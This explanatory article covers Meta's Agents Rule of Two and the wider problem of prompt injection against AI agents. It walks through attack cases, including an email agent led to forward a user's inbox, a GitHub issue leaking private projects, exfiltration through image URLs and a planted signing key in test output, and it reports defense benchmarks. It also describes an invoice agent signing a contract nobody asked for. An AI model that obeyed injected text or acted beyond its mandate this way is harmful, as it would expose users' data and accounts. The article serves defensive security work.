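# Meta's Agents Rule of Two for AI agent security

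## What Meta's rule says and the problem it answers

The Agents Rule of Two is a design rule for AI agents that Meta published on its AI blog on 31 October 2025. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it can process input that an attacker may have written, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have supervision.

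The rule addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent does what the attacker wants. Nobody has found a way to make language models immune to this. Meta therefore assumes that some attacks will succeed in taking over the model, and tries to limit what the attacker gains. The company claims that following the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of security risks. The word suggests firmer protection than a filter for malicious emails, which works only some of the time. For example, an agent that has no means of sending email cannot send one, however clever the attacker's wording. Whether a developer gets that protection depends on how they take a property away from the agent, which Meta's post covers fairly briefly.

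### Agents, tools and context windows

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as email or a browser, that it can use to carry out a task. The model only reads and writes text, so to use a tool it writes a request in an agreed format. A surrounding program, called the harness, recognises the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then writes its next step, which may be another request. An agent arranging a meeting might repeat this loop a dozen times, checking calendars and looking up addresses before it sends an invitation.

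Nobody programs the order of those steps in advance. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, illustrates the consequences with invoice processing. Ordinary invoice software checks each invoice against fixed rules and stops when something falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and the correspondence around it, and picks its own tools. It might notice that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and pay for a renewal so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both fall within the agent's limits, yet the agent has entered into a contract that nobody asked it to sign. This example involves no attacker, but an attacker who can influence what the agent reads can exploit the same freedom.

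An agent's context window is all the text the model reads when it chooses its next step. *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's technical documentation for the Claude models, likens it to working memory. It holds the developer's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's messages, any documents and the result of every tool call. Earlier text normally stays there, so if an agent opens a malicious email at its third step, the model is normally still reading that email at the thirtieth.

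Under Meta's rule, a session is a run of the agent that starts with a fresh context window and ends when the harness discards that context.

### Why an email can hijack an agent

Language models cannot reliably tell their user's requests from requests contained in the text they read. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains that models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, but that they follow them whoever wrote them. This happens because the developer's text, the user's text and the text of a web page are all "glued together into a sequence of tokens" (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). If a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page says that the user wants private data sent to a certain address, there is a very good chance that the model will send it, though it may not do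 so every time because its responses vary. A developer can make this less likely by adding a warning to the model's standing instructions, but cannot know that the warning will work against every phrasing of the attack.

Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and for decades attackers have typed fragments of SQL into web forms in the hope that the database would run them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 with SQL injection in mind.

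In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the cure for SQL injection does not carry over to prompt injection. In his example, a recruiter's system scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview, and the model follows it. A database can separate commands from data, but a model has no equivalent internal separation because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training a model to prioritise its developer's instructions, or marking outside text as data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection from well-built sites.

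In *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (2025), which Willison reviewed, Google specialists Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive acknowledge that current models do not rigorously separate instructions from untrustworthy outside input. They add that an agent's loop increases the risk, because malicious data can take over at each new planning cycle.

The harm a prompt injection can do depends on the agent's tools. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, began with a translation program that pastes the user's text after the words "Translate the following into French". A user who tells the model to forget the translation and recite a pirate poem will probably get the poem, which harms no one. The same trick could do more damage if the model had access to an email account. David C suggests estimating the risk by imagining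 the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them on their behalf, and argues that no one can fix this weakness in language models. A designer who accepts this will spend less effort on blocking malicious text and more on limiting what the model can do.

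Many people use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, in which a user coaxes a chatbot into breaking its maker's rules, for example to get a recipe for napalm. Jailbreaking embarrasses the maker, but in a prompt injection the attacker is usually a third party, and the victim is the user or the company whose agent is attacked. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as a problem for the AI companies.

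### The two sources of the rule

Meta names two inspirations for its rule. The older one, which also supplied the name, comes from Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds its Chrome browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, noted that Chromium's developers added the rule to their documentation in 2019. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* says that code handling data from the internet should combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege.

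An input is untrustworthy if the browser cannot verify its source, or if its format is so complicated that programmers are unlikely to handle every case correctly. Unsafe languages, such as C and C++, lack memory safety, so a programmer's mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not access. An attacker who knows of such a mistake can craft, for instance, an image file that exploits it and takes control of the program. High privilege means, roughly, that the program can do anything the user can do, with all of the user's files and accounts.

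When code combines all three, a single ordinary bug is typically a vulnerability of high or critical severity. Such bugs are common. The Chromium project cites an estimate by Matt Miller of Microsoft that memory-safety problems make up about 70% of the vulnerabilities that security updates fix each year, and adds that as of March 2019 only about 5 of 130 public critical bugs in Chromium were not obviously due to memory corruption. The Chrome security team will therefore generally refuse new code that combines the three, so the programmer has to remove one. They can rewrite the code in a memory-safe language such as Rust, verify cryptographically that the data come from a company they trust, or move the risky work into a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that cannot reach the systems or data outside it. For example, a sandboxed process can convert a complicated image into a plain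 grid of pixels and pass only the grid to the privileged part of the browser. An attacker may still corrupt the sandboxed process, but they can reach little of value from there and would find it hard to use a grid of pixels for a further attack.

The parallel with agents is close, but one difference helps explain the form of Meta's rule. One item on Chromium's list, the unsafe language, is the flaw itself, and programmers can remove it by rewriting the code. Agent developers cannot remove the equivalent flaw, because no available language model reliably separates instructions from data. Meta therefore leaves the flaw off its list and treats it as a constant. It keeps untrustworthy input almost unchanged and splits "high privilege" into two properties, what the agent can reach and what it can do.

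That division comes from Meta's other source, the "lethal trifecta", which Willison described on 16 June 2025 as the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can be made to send private data to someone who should not have it, which is called exfiltration.

A test by Invariant Labs, which Willison described in his August 2025 talk, shows how easily an agent can be made to leak private data. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had an official connector that let agents read public and private projects, read the comments that outsiders post as "issues", and propose changes. The testers posted an issue in a public project, complaining that the project's author was not better known. They asked for a new chapter about the author and a list of everything else the author was working on,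 and added that the author did not care about privacy. An agent with access to the account wrote the chapter and proposed it in public, including details of the author's private projects, among them a plan for a move to South America.

An agent can leak data through any tool that can make a web request, even if it has no email account. In a common version of the attack, the model writes the stolen data into the address of an image on the attacker's server. When the chat window loads the image, the server logs the address and the data in it. The trifecta is practical advice because the attacker needs a way to reach the agent, data to steal and a way to send the data out, and removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

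The trifecta, however, covers only data theft. Willison himself warned that an agent whose tools can do damage without leaking anything is a separate worry. For example, suppose an agent manages a customer database, reads email from customers and has no channel to the outside. Because it lacks one part of the trifecta, no one can use it to steal the records, but a malicious email could still make it delete them.

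Meta closed this gap by extending the third item, property C, to cover agents that can "change state" as well as those that can communicate externally. Changing state means altering something outside the agent's own context, for instance by deleting a file, editing a record or making a payment. Meta also widened "private data" to include sensitive systems. Two days after Meta's post, Willison (2025) wrote in *New prompt injection papers* that adding "change state" "neatly solves" the weakness of his own formula. He also reported that researchers had just broken twelve published defenses against prompt injection, and concluded that Meta's rule was the best practical advice available until a reliable defense exists.

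### The wording of the rule

Meta gives each property a letter and a short definition, and a diagram in the post adds some detail.

- Property A: "An agent can process untrustworthy inputs." The concern is any text from outside that may contain a prompt injection, such as inbound email or web pages.
- Property B: "An agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data." Meta's diagram mentions users' private data, company secrets, source code, and the settings of production systems, meaning the live systems that a company's business runs on.
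- Property C: "An agent can change state or communicate externally." This takes in actions that write or overwrite something, and also any web request or tool call that could carry data to an attacker.

All three definitions describe what the agent "can" do, so a developer can check them before the agent has done anything. An agent with free access to the web has property A even if every page it has opened so far was harmless.

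Meta says agents must have no more than two of these properties "within a session". The limit applies to a session because text accumulates in the context window, and an attacker's text can influence every step after it enters. It therefore makes no difference whether the agent reads the malicious email before or after it gains access to the payroll. A new session starts with a fresh context window, without the attacker's text, so the agent may then have a different pair of properties. Meta also allows an agent to change pairs during a session in some cases, for example when it loses its ability to communicate before it switches from the internet to internal systems.

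The rule applies "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection", but Meta does not specify how reliable detection would have to be before developers could drop the rule. Meta calls prompt injection a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all large language models, and if David C is right about the cause, developers may need the rule for a long time. Its stated aim is only to avoid the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection, not to prevent lesser ones or make agents safe in general.

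Some tasks require all three properties at once. If an agent cannot split such a task across sessions, Meta states that it should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Human approval means that a person confirms or rejects a proposed action before the agent carries it out.

That leaves three pairs that an agent may have without supervision. Meta writes them as [AB], [AC] and [BC], and describes an imaginary product for each.

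| Pair | What the agent can do | What the developer restricts | Meta's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| [AB] | Process untrusted input; reach private data or sensitive systems | Changing state and communicating externally | A travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's personal details, but asks for confirmation before it books or pays |
| [AC] | Process untrusted input; change state or communicate externally | Access to private data and sensitive systems | A research assistant that browses freely from a sandbox, without the user's logged-in accounts |
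| [BC] | Reach private data or sensitive systems; change state or communicate externally | Untrusted input | A coding agent that alters a company's internal systems, but reads only material that passes a filter on who wrote it |

The third column refers to restricting a property because Meta's examples rarely remove one altogether. The travel assistant makes bookings, for example, but Meta counts it as [AB] because a person confirms every action. Human approval is also the remedy Meta prescribes for agents with all three properties, so the assistant could also be described, consistently with Meta's text, as a supervised agent that has property C. The choice of label matters little, but the ambiguity means that counting properties is only the start of an assessment. The security of an agent with two properties also depends on how well the control keeps out the third.

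The first public disagreement about the rule concerned the pair [AC]. Meta's original diagram labeled each overlap of two properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state may do harm even without access to private systems or sensitive data, and regretted that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta who had shared the unsigned post on Twitter, replied on Hacker News that property B covers any sensitive system, private or not. He explained that an agent without B may write and communicate freely, but only with systems that do not matter to the user's security, as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed "safe" to "lower risk" in the diagram. In the same discussion, a copy of which is on the site frontpage, Ayzenberg said the rule sets a minimum bar and does not describe a sufficient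 level of security.

His answer meets the objection, but it makes the rule depend on the developer identifying every sensitive system. If a sensitive system is any system where an attacker could do serious harm, then by definition an agent without property B cannot do serious harm. But a developer who overlooks a sensitive system will conclude that the agent is [AC] when it has all three properties, and nothing in the rule would reveal the mistake.

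### The Email-Bot example

Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot. The bot summarises new messages from all sorts of senders, reads the existing inbox for background, and sends replies on the user's behalf, so it has all three properties.

1. The attacker sends the user a spam email. Somewhere in it is an instruction to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker.
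2. Email-Bot opens the message in order to summarise it, and the instruction enters the context window. This step needs property A.
3. The model treats the instruction as part of its task and reads the inbox. The user's private messages are now in the context window too. This step needs property B.
4. The model calls a tool named Send-New-Email, with the attacker's address as the recipient and the private messages in the body. This step needs property C.

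Every tool has worked as its developer intended, with permissions the user granted. The attacker has not guessed a password or broken into a server.

A [BC] version of Email-Bot stops the attack at the second step by processing only messages from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the spam email never reaches the context window. The bot can still access the inbox and send messages freely, but it is less useful because much of the mail people would like help with comes from strangers.

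In an [AC] version, the model may read the spam and follow the instruction, but at the third step it finds nothing to collect. Meta's example is a bot in a test environment with no access to sensitive data or systems. This restriction protects the inbox, but an email assistant has little to offer without access to one. The [AC] pair suits other products better, such as the research assistant in the table.

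The [AB] version lets the attack run furthest. The model reads the spam, follows the instruction and gathers the private messages. The safeguard comes only at the fourth step, where the bot can send new email only to trusted recipients, or a person has to check each draft before it goes out. By then the attacker controls the model and the private messages are in the context window, so the safeguard works only if Send-New-Email is the only way to get data out. If the bot can also load images from arbitrary addresses, the attacker can use the image trick instead of email.

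Meta presents the two [AB] controls as alternatives, which they are against the theft. But its post also mentions that an attacker might want Email-Bot to send phishing messages to the user's friends, and the controls are not equivalent against that attack. The friends are presumably on the list of trusted recipients, so a bot that may write to them freely can deliver the phishing message without breaking any restriction. A person who reads the draft has at least a chance of noticing. A developer who tests the design only against theft would miss this difference.

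The phishing variant also shows why Ayzenberg's broad reading of property B matters. A developer might remove the bot's access to old messages and classify it as [AC] because no private data remain. But if the bot still sends from the user's real account, an attacker can use it to impersonate the user. The classification is useful only if the account counts as a sensitive system, and on that reading the bot still has all three properties.

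### What the rule does not cover

Meta lists several dangers that an agent may pose even if it follows the rule. Some have little or nothing to do with prompt injection: the agent may make mistakes or invent facts, make an attacker more capable, add to the spread of spam, or hold more privileges than it should. The invoice agent that renewed a subscription on its own initiative is one example. Even if it had read only documents from trusted colleagues, which would make it [BC] and compliant, it would still have committed the company to a contract.

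The rule also does not cover lesser results of prompt injection. Meta's example is misinformation in the agent's answer. An [AB] Email-Bot that cannot send anything to a stranger can still summarise a malicious email the way the attacker wants, and tell the user that a false invoice is genuine or that a meeting has moved. Whether this is a lesser consequence depends on what the user does next, since someone who pays the false invoice has carried out the fourth step of the attack by hand.

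A control can also fail. A person may approve an action without reading the warning, so the human approval meant to turn off property C doesn't do so. Meta recommends defense in depth, which means layering protections so that no single failure is decisive. It says the rule is not enough on its own and calls it "a supplement — and not a substitute" for established principles such as least privilege.

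An agent can satisfy Meta's rule while badly violating least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access it needs. The coding agent in Meta's example has access to some of a company's production systems. If it had access to all of them, it would still be [BC] and the rule would still permit it, but a single error could do far more damage. David C mentions a principle, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that connects the two concerns: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have only the powers its owner would be willing to give the stranger.

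## Why the rule removes capabilities instead of filtering attacks

Meta claims that its rule deterministically reduces the severity of attacks, meaning the damage they do once they have worked. The claim does not cover how often attacks work, and an [AB] or [AC] agent may well obey malicious text as often as an agent with no restrictions.

The word "deterministically" makes sense if we assume that an attacker controls the model completely and can make it write any request. The harness still determines which requests run, and it can only run the tools it has. If none of those tools can send anything out, the probability that the agent emails the attacker is zero for every attack, including those not yet invented.

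A filter examines incoming text and blocks whatever looks like a prompt injection, but it leaves the email tool available. Leaks become rarer, perhaps much rarer, but they remain possible, and the attacker can keep looking for wording that gets through. Training a model to ignore injections also only makes it less likely to obey them.

On this reading, the rule guarantees that certain outcomes cannot happen but does not measure the remaining risk. Removing the email tool, for example, does not prevent a misleading summary. Meta recommends its own filter, Prompt Guard, as a complement to the rule.

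### How small failure rates add up

An attacker whose email fails can send another with almost no effort. If a single attempt has probability p of getting past all the defenses, it fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a defense stops 99% of attempts, the probability that 500 attempts all fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The attacker therefore has about a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once.

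| Chance that one attempt succeeds | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 0% (the agent lacks the capability) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a defense cuts an attack's success rate to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. An attacker has even odds of succeeding at least once after 69 attempts if each has a 1% chance of success, and after 693 if each has a 0.1% chance. Whether that is enough protection depends on how many attempts the attacker can make before someone notices, which the developer of an email assistant can't easily control.

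Because the independence assumption is wrong, the formula can overestimate or underestimate the attacker's success rate. It overestimates the rate when some agents are more vulnerable than others. If half of all agents obey 2% of malicious emails and the other half never obey any, the average is still 1%. But after 500 attempts on each agent, the attacker has taken over nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so the overall success rate is about 50% instead of 99.3%. The formula also overestimates the rate when a defender blocks a sender after a few suspicious messages.

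On the other hand, an attacker who sees why an attempt failed can write a better one, so p rises over successive attempts. Attackers can also reuse successful wording, since what works against one copy of a model has a good chance of working against the same model in other people's accounts.

In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, repeated attempts helped attackers a great deal, but much less than the formula predicts. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before acting. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, the 17.8% rate would have pushed the chance of at least one success past 78.6%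 by the eighth attempt and made success practically certain long before the 200th.

### What the guarantee depends on

The zero in the last row of the table holds only if something other than the model enforces the limit. To stop an agent from sending email, for example, the developer has to leave the email tool out of the harness or withhold the password or access key it needs. A line in the standing instructions that forbids sending email isn't enough, because the model may not follow it. The harness must also refuse any request for a tool the agent isn't supposed to have, however the model phrases it.

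The developer must also have classified the agent's inputs, data and tools correctly. For example, if adding a guest to a calendar event sends that guest an email with a description the agent wrote, an agent with that calendar tool has property C whether or not its developer knows it. A developer might also trust a document that outsiders can edit, or overlook real customers' records in a test database.

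The guarantee is conditional, and the developer may be wrong about the conditions. Removing capabilities moves the uncertainty from the model to ordinary software and bookkeeping. This is still an improvement because an engineer can inspect a list of tools and permanently fix a mistake in it. An attacker can exploit the mistake until then, but can't persuade the agent to use a tool it doesn't have.

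Relying on a reviewer instead of removing a property makes security depend on probability again. Suppose 1% of attempts hijack the model and a person wrongly approves 10% of the resulting actions. If the two failures are unrelated, 0.1% of attempts succeed, and the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 39.4% (the second row of the table). That is far lower than the 99.3% without a reviewer and may be good enough for some products, but it isn't a deterministic reduction. The failures may also be related, since an attacker who expects a reviewer can make the malicious action look routine. Meta hopes that "oversight agents" will eventually do some of the approving, but they would also be language models with their own error rates.

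Even a perfectly enforced limit restricts only the agent's own actions. In March 2026, staff at Meta exposed data by following bad advice from an internal agent. Removing the agent's ability to change or send anything would not have prevented this, because the staff carried out the harmful step with their own permissions. The rule limits what an attacker could make an agent do, so it offers little protection when the agent is simply wrong and someone believes it.

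### How defenses fare against persistent attackers

When Meta published its rule, the evidence on filters and training was discouraging. Three weeks earlier, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) had reported tests of twelve published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaking. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defenses' inventors had claimed that almost no attacks got through, often after testing against a fixed list of known attacks. Adaptive attacks, which the attacker repeatedly revises to beat a specific defense, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

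Two of the defenses try to keep the model's attention on the user's request. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as rarely as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The team also ran an online competition in which over 500 people attacked the defenses by hand, and the participants succeeded in every scenario.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken at all, not how much computing power that would take. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to the danger from a casual spammer. They argue that a defense shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it within a day, which seems right for anything that protects bank accounts or company secrets. They hoped that better testing would lead to reliable defenses, but Willison, who discussed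 the paper together with Meta's rule, did not expect any soon.

Developers often harden an agent by attacking it with an automated tool, collecting the attacks that work and retraining the model on them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) gives one reason this training can disappoint, and also shows some real progress. The study ran two existing attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks and retrained two small models on the results, using two training methods. It then tested each retrained agent on 40 different tasks from AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking work.

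He and colleagues tested each agent against three kinds of attack not used in its training. Two were adaptive, with about 250 attempts per task. The success rate of the most effective attack on each agent ranged from 12.5% to 47.5%.

The tool that found more attacks usually produced the weaker agent. Against the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. After the agents were retrained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and is rewarded for good ones, attackers hijacked the PISmith-trained agent on 19 of the 40 test tasks and the RL-Hammer-trained agent on 11. PISmith's agent also did worse in two of the other three combinations of model and training method.

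He and colleagues think the tools kept finding the same few tricks in new wording, though they present this as a likely explanation and not the only possible one. Their own system, PIPETTE, tries to make the attack tool look for new tricks:

1. A language model describes, in general terms, how each successful attack redirected the agent.
2. The system reduces these descriptions to a dictionary of recurring strategies.
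3. A second model scores, from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary already explains each new successful attack.
4. The attack tool earns a bonus of 1 minus that score, so a reworded old trick earns almost nothing and an unfamiliar one earns nearly the full bonus. Failed attacks earn no bonus.
5. The system rebuilds the dictionary at intervals and keeps the old entries, so the tool can't profit by returning to an earlier trick.

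PIPETTE then trains the agent to look for instructions in the text it has just received and to check whether each planned tool call serves something the user requested before it acts. During training, the system also compares how likely each word of the agent's response would be if someone had told the agent to ignore the injection and if someone had told it to obey. It rewards words that are more likely when the agent is told to ignore the injection. This gives the agent more precise feedback than a single verdict on the whole task. A single verdict can teach an agent to give up whenever it sees something suspicious.

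The complete system did much better, cutting the success rate of the stronger of the two adaptive attacks from 17.5% to 2.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B, and from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B. Across these models and both adaptive attacks, the attack success rate with the complete system ranged from 0% to 10%.

These figures come from a small, demanding test. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* notes that the researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so 10% is not an estimate for ordinary use. But the attacks came from a small model with no instructions tailored to PIPETTE. A determined attacker would have a better model and a reason to study the defense.

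He and colleagues also measured how filters affect an agent's ability to finish its users' tasks. Against one type of attack on Qwen3-4B, Prompt Guard let through only 0.24% of attempts, but the agent finished only 16.19% of tasks because the filter discards a suspicious document whole, including the information the agent needs. The PIPETTE-trained agent let through 1.43% of attempts and finished 58.10% of tasks. Prompt Guard stopped every attempt of two other attack types but let 31.19% of a fourth type succeed, so a developer who tested it only on the first three would have thought it nearly perfect.

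One comparison in the study doesn't fit well with the case for structural limits, because CaMeL, a structural design, did worse than training. In CaMeL, one model writes the plan from the user's request alone, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the outside text. In tests of five types of fixed attack on Qwen3-4B, attackers succeeded 1.71% of the time against CaMeL and 0.48% of the time against the PIPETTE-trained agent.

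The likely explanation is that CaMeL prevents an injection from adding a new tool to a finished plan, but outside text may still influence how the agent uses the tools already in it. If the user has asked for a payment, for example, the plan must include the payment tool. Removing a capability guarantees only that the agent can't use that capability. The comparison also used fixed attacks, which tend to make training look most effective.

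### What the AI companies report

The companies' own tests cover much larger models. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, compares Muse Spark, the first model in Meta's Muse family, with three competitors on AgentDojo and on ART, a test from the security company Gray Swan. Meta measured the share of attacks that succeeded on a single attempt.

| Model | Developer | AgentDojo | ART |
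|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | Meta | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Meta tested the models without the extra protections that a finished product might add. It presents the agent tests as a baseline for future products because most of the tests assumed that an attacker could exploit tools that users had connected, and Meta's assistant did not yet let users connect tools. Even so, Meta's model was the weakest of the four on both tests, and Meta acknowledges that the model's resistance to prompt injection is "still maturing".

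A single score of this kind can mislead. Attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.6, which looks almost immune in the table, on 17.8% of first attempts when it operated a computer. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment without any additional safeguards. The difference between these settings is larger than the difference between developers in Meta's table. Someone building an agent therefore needs a score for that agent, and a general score for its model is a poor substitute.

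Later Claude models did far better in the settings where Opus 4.6 was weak. hugobowne's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card (*Section 8*) gives a single-attempt attack success rate of 0.43% for computer use. When the model used a web browser, attackers broke through in one of 148 test environments, compared with 80.41% for Opus 4.6, and additional safeguards brought the rate to zero. On a broader test of injections in outside content, attackers succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt and 4.8% to 6.1% within 100 attempts. The formula for independent attempts predicts 9.5%, which here is no more than about twice the observed rate.

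Claude Opus 5 improved on this again. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser result does not show that the true success rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try, a true rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. But the scenarios are not a random sample, and real attackers will look for attacks the testers left out.

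OpenAI separates direct injections, which arrive through the chat, from indirect ones, which arrive in web pages, documents and other outside content. Indirect injections matter more for agents. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that in October OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a score of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect. If the second score means that 2.87% of attempts succeed, and attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts.

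TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found the same gap between direct and indirect attacks for an earlier OpenAI model. However, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whether developers can drop the rule yet

The 2026 evidence indicates that developers still cannot reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, so Meta's condition for dropping the rule has not been met. The best models now resist nearly all single attempts in some settings, which was not true a year earlier. But attack success rates rise when attackers can try repeatedly, they vary widely across settings, and nobody has shown that they stay near zero against attackers with the time and resources to study a particular product.

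The remaining failures matter because an agent can have many users. Suppose a personal assistant has a million users, each user receives one malicious email a year, and 0.1% of these emails succeed. Attackers would compromise a thousand accounts a year. If the assistant had all three properties and ran without supervision, they could make it send out the private messages of each account's owner.

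Meta's rule may be too strict for agents with good defenses that handle small, reversible transactions. Businesses routinely tolerate some failures. Banks, for example, accept a certain amount of card fraud because they can refund the customer. This argument is much weaker when the damage can't be undone, as when private messages leak or a database without a backup is deleted, because one successful attack may be all the attacker needs.

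Meta does not appear to rely only on its models to resist prompt injection. In April it was still working on ways to detect injections and let people intervene. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* reports that Meta recommends human confirmation before its later Muse Wonder models take irreversible actions.

Meta has set no threshold for what counts as reliable, so developers will have to choose their own. A reasonable standard would be an attack success rate that stays acceptably low after hundreds of adaptive attempts by testers who know how the defenses work, measured on the finished agent with its real tools. The acceptable rate would be lower for an agent that manages a company's payroll than for one that books restaurant tables.

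## Keeping untrusted text away from the agent

A [BC] agent can reach private data or sensitive systems and act on them without anyone's approval, as long as it reads only text that no attacker could have written. If the developer achieves that, prompt injection can't happen.

The other two pairs still limit the damage after an attacker takes over the model, but [BC] does not. If a single malicious document gets past the filter, it reaches a model that can already open and change the valuable systems, and the agent has all three properties from then on.

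### Meta's internal coder

Meta's example of this pair is the High-Velocity Internal Coder, a coding agent that can read and change some of a company's production systems. Meta considers an engineer's approval of each change a valuable extra layer, but the developers want the agent to work at a scale that constant approvals would prevent. They therefore use what Meta calls "author-lineage" to filter every source that enters the agent's context window. People review material that the filter has wrongly blocked and can release it to the agent.

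Suppose a coding agent is investigating failed payments. The filter lets it read the payment code, the engineers' design notes and a colleague's description of the fault, but holds back a customer's bug report. If the agent needs that report, an engineer reads it and lets it through.

This review takes much less time than approving every action, but a mistake can do more harm. Releasing a malicious document may let an attacker control the agent for the rest of the session, whereas wrongly approving an action allows only that action. The reviewer also needs to see the exact text the model will receive, because a web page or formatted document can contain words that a person viewing it on a screen would not notice.

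GitHub runs a filter of this kind in a gateway between its data and agents that do routine work on software projects. Whenever a tool call returns an issue, a comment or a proposed code change, the gateway checks the author's relationship to the project and whether the project has merged the content into its main branch. It removes anything below the chosen trust level before it reaches the model, and logs the removal so people can inspect it later. According to GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance, the filter applies automatically to every public repository.

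Attackers can't get past an author filter by changing what they write. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* lists ways around content filters, such as splitting an attack across several fields, but none of them gives an outsider the status of a project maintainer. However, filtering by author also keeps the agent from seeing honest outsiders' bug reports, which can be some of the most useful text a public project receives.

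### What the developer has to classify

An author filter works only if it covers every route into the context window, including some that look internal.

| Source | Who may have put text there |
|---|---|
| Emails | The sender, and anyone whose words the sender quotes or forwards |
| Web pages | The site's owner, advertisers, and visitors who post reviews or comments |
| Shared documents | Everyone who can edit or comment, or could in the past |
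| Code repositories | Every contributor, and the authors of any outside packages copied in |
| Logs | Anyone whose activity the system records, including anonymous visitors |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier, and anyone who can update it |
| Tool results | Whoever wrote the data that the tool fetched or the code that it ran |

Logs are easy to mistake for trusted text because the company's own software writes them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists log entries and database records among the places where injections can arrive. For example, a web server may record the address that a visitor requested, word for word. A stranger can put instructions in that address, and an agent may later read them in the log while diagnosing a fault.

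Code is harder to keep away from a coding agent, which can't work without reading it. For a session that a developer starts, *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) treats the developer's request, the standing instructions and the developer's private settings as trusted. It treats all command output and everything from the working repository as untrusted, including code comments and instruction files that the harness loads automatically.

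Even test results belong on the untrusted side, because they can contain an attacker's text even when the agent runs the tests itself on its own user's project. For example, suppose an attacker plants a file that the project's tests use. When the agent runs the tests, the output includes an official-looking note that a signing key has changed and that the build needs the new one, which is included in the note. If the agent installs that key, the attacker can forge login tokens.

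Bouras and colleagues gave a coding agent five repair jobs and planted injections in five places, including project documentation, source files and tool output. Under three conventional permission schemes, the agent carried out the injected action in 33 to 47 of 75 runs. Their remedy restricts the agent's permissions rather than keeping the text out.

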